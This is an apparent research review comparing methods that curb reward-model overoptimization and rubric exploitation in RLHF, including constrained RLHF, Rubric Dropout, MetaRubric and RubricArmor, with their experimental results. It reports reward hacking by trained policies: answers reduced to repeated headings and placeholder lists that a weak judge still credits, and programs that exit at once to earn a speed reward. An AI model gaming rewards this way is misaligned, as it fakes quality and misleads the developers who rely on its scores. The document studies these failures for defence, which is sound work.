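*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for rewards with several components. The policy was GPT-2, so the design matters more now than the scores. It was trained to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward component, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real next line, and the other measured whether the generated and real lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The reference score averaged other automatic measures of wording and variety, with no human ratings.

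The team first trained policies on each component alone, without a KL penalty. Both times, the reference score rose and then fell as the component kept rising. They call the component's value where the reference score peaks its *proxy point*. They used the same runs to estimate the reference score for each combination of the two components, and found that the best combination differed from the two separate proxy points. Targets based on this combination produced better policies.

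Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the components. But they did not vary the correlation, so the experiment shows only that the best level for one component depends on the level of the other.

In the version that worked best, the policy tries to stay close to the starting model while bringing each component to its target. Training adjusts each component's weight $\mu_i$ as it goes:

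$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the target, $v_i$ is the component's current average, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the target for METEOR is 0.20, its weight rises when its average is 0.17 and falls when its average is 0.23. The weight can become negative, and then the policy loses reward for raising the component further.

Over five runs of 128,000 steps, this method reached a higher reference score than ordinary PPO with the best fixed weights from 10 trial runs. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. But it needed accurate targets. When the targets were 10% too low, the reference score levelled off early, and when they were 10% too high, the score peaked and then fell.

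Finding the targets also took 10 runs. A search that adjusted them during a single run of 256,000 steps did well, but it sometimes settled on a lower local maximum. With only two components, it may also have started near a good pair of targets. Both approaches need access to the reference score during development, and the team used the same score to judge the results, so a flaw in the score would have affected the targets without showing up in the evaluation.

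### Later versions of the method

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with a single learned reward model. Other researchers adapted it to GRPO, but mostly to enforce minimum standards. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm with the same update rule, except that weights cannot fall below zero. This algorithm pushes a component up to its target but does not stop it from rising further, so it gives no protection once the component passes its proxy point.

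In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) instead limit how often a policy may break a rule, for example to 1% of attempts, and raise the rule's weight when the policy exceeds that limit. They found that GRPO can distort these learned weights. If training adds the components together before normalising them, a component that varies little within a group has less influence than its weight should give it.

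Suppose a task reward and a rule each have a weight of 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 in a group. If they are uncorrelated, normalising their weighted sum gives them effective weights of 0.98 and 0.20. Normalising each component separately keeps the weights equal. In a grid game, a driving benchmark and mathematics, separate normalisation helped policies stay within their limits without doing worse at the task. These tests measured compliance with rules rather than exploitation.

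When Li and colleagues compared ways to combine rewards, policies trained with constraints also gave up correctness for a reward that was easier to earn. In their programming tests, policies trained with conventional ways of combining rewards learned to earn the speed reward by writing programs that exited at once. A target for a component's average can be met without that component and correctness occurring in the same answer, whereas a gate requires them to occur together.

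### Leaving out criteria at random

Setting a target for every component is impractical for rubrics, which may have 30 criteria for each prompt. *Rubric Dropout* describes a method that needs no targets. At each training step, it removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still checks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

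Before GRPO's normalisation, dropout does not change which answers earn more reward on average. It mainly adds noise, which is greatest when an answer's lead depends on one criterion. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. An answer that leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion has an average lead of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An answer that leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria has the same average lead, but a standard deviation of only 0.16. The paper presents this as an intuition rather than an established explanation. Since a trick still earns reward whenever its criterion remains, dropout seems more likely to slow exploitation than to stop it.

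The experiments trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded answers to a separate set of prompts with their own criteria, taken from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude, which costs 20 times as much, was not used in training.

The paper uses two signs of exploitation. The first is a fall in Claude's score while GPT-4o-mini's score rises. Strictness alone would make Claude, the reference judge, give lower scores throughout, but it would not make those scores fall during training. The second sign is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepts and Claude rejects.

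Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at about step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, many answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. The table shows Claude's scores as percentages. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and model size | Peak without dropout | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
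|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The share of wrongly credited criteria also fell in every setting. With 50% dropout, it went from 40.4% to 37.2% for the largest medical policy and from 37.3% to 29.5% for the largest science policy.

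The medical gains could be due to chance. Almost every result comes from a single run, but the team ran the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. One run scored 26.2, and the other scored 23.1, which is about the same as the score without dropout. The seven-point gain for the largest science policy is more convincing because it is much larger than the three-point gap between those two runs.

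Even there, dropout only reduced the decline. The score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers have no reference judge they can use to decide when to stop.

Dropout barely slowed learning. The largest science policies peaked at about step 200 with or without it, and peak scores were similar in all settings. Late in training, rewards on the full training rubrics differed by at most 1.5 points. But removing 60% of criteria lowered the largest medical policy's score to 27.7.

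Random removal works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. In the reported comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. But for the medical policy that the team trained twice with each method, Block Dropout scored higher in one comparison (25.9 vs. 23.1) and lower in the other (25.1 vs. 26.2).

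The team also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that some answers in a group meet and others fail. It did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a score of 27.0 for the largest medical policy. The paper suggests that the method may put more weight on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

### Rewriting criteria in response to errors

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) also changes the weights during training, but bases the changes on a separate check of the policy's errors. Fan and Yoon start from a mistake they call *vacuous credit*, in which a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer lacks the required content. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ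 between regions, but the judge still gives credit.

To measure the problem, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. GPT-4o-mini therefore withdrew credit only 11 percentage points more often when the required content was deleted than when generic statements were. Some answers may never have contained the required content, but giving them credit would still be wrong.

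In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores on each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit, so if the answer about check-ups scored 0.9, 0 and 0.5, it would get nothing for that criterion. The reward also falls by up to half for irrelevant, incoherent or padded answers. On three of the four benchmarks, a small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's answer, and the policy gets extra reward when the small model succeeds.

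Training pauses at intervals to update the rubric. Criteria that the policy fails more often than average gain weight:

$$w_g \leftarrow w_g\, e^{0.1\,(L_g - \bar L)}$$

Here $w_g$ is the weight of a group of similar criteria, $L_g$ is the policy's failure rate on them, and $\bar L$ is the average failure rate. If the policy fails a group 70% of the time and the average is 50%, the group's weight rises by about 2%. The method limits the total increase to 20% and stops minor criteria from outweighing essential ones.

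MetaRubric also rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision must bring the verdicts closer to those of a reference panel on held-out answers without changing the underlying requirement. By the end of training on HealthBench, MetaRubric had revised 45.2% of the criteria.

On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with expert answers, MetaRubric raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 76.8%, compared with 70.0% for GRPO with a fixed judge. But DAPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 76.6%, just one fewer correct answer on the 500-question test. With Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard, MetaRubric scored 13.0, GRPO 10.6, and Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant, 13.3. Each result comes from a single run.

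In an ablation with Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard, keeping the wording and weights fixed lowered the score by 3.2 points, while removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. Yet a new policy trained on the final rubric scored only 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the starting model and 10.6 for GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each one responds to the policy's current errors. The benchmark results do not show whether training with MetaRubric reduced vacuous credit.

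### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues' RubricArmor revises each rubric to catch bad answers that meet every criterion. A judge that cannot see the rubric confirms that the answer is faulty. RubricArmor accepts a revision only if the bad answer then fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change. The process stops early if three rounds in a row produce no revision.

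Revision made the rubrics 7.0 percentage points more accurate at picking the better of two answers when the attacking model wrote complete bad answers, but 1.6 points more accurate when it only described possible faults. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria.

The team then trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 user prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge and GPT-4.1 as the test judge. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the largest policy had a win rate of 40.0% when trained with rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* and 39.6% with RubricArmor's. Correcting for answer length reversed the order, with win rates of 31.9% and 33.6%.

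The same policy averaged 32.2 on HealthBench-Hard, while the next-best method averaged 30.8. Yang and colleagues call such results indirect evidence of less exploitation because they compared finished policies and did not track a reference score during training.

### Which causes can each method address?

| Method | What it changes | What it can address | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | The rubric, before training | Missing or vague criteria | Tricks that the attacking model does not find |
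| Constrained RLHF | Weights | A component that stops tracking quality at a known level | Qualities that no component measures |
| MetaRubric | Weights and wording | Vague criteria and credit for absent content | Missing criteria |
| Rubric Dropout | The set of criteria | Tricks that rely on one criterion | Missing criteria and mistakes that affect most criteria |

None of these methods fully addresses compensation. RubricArmor looks for answers that meet every criterion, so it can miss an answer that fails an essential one but earns nearly all the other points. Regrouping the criteria addresses this problem more directly. MetaRubric can clarify a requirement but cannot add a new one, because each revision must preserve the original meaning.

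Judge errors are also hard to remove from within the method. GPT-5.4-mini gives all three of MetaRubric's scores, proposes the revisions and supplies the reference panel, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage. A stronger judge reduces such errors. RubricArmor helps a weak judge by putting the necessary facts in the criteria. On two of three benchmarks, its rubrics improved accuracy most when GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge tested, applied them.

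*Rubric Dropout* has the most direct evidence on exploitation, because a judge from another company scored the policies throughout training on separate prompts and criteria. However, that judge still used rubrics, so it could have missed the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found only when judges rated answers without rubrics. MetaRubric's most independent result was measured against expert answers in PubMedQA, but its training rubrics contained the correct answer to each training question. The training and test judges were both OpenAI models for MetaRubric's other benchmarks and for RubricArmor's. In constrained RLHF, the reference score used for evaluation was also used to set the targets.

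Yang and colleagues describe RubricArmor as complementary to methods that act during training, such as dropout, but they did not test a combination. The two could conflict, because RubricArmor is designed to make every criterion check something different. If only one criterion detects a particular fault, the policy can commit that fault without losing reward whenever dropout removes that criterion.
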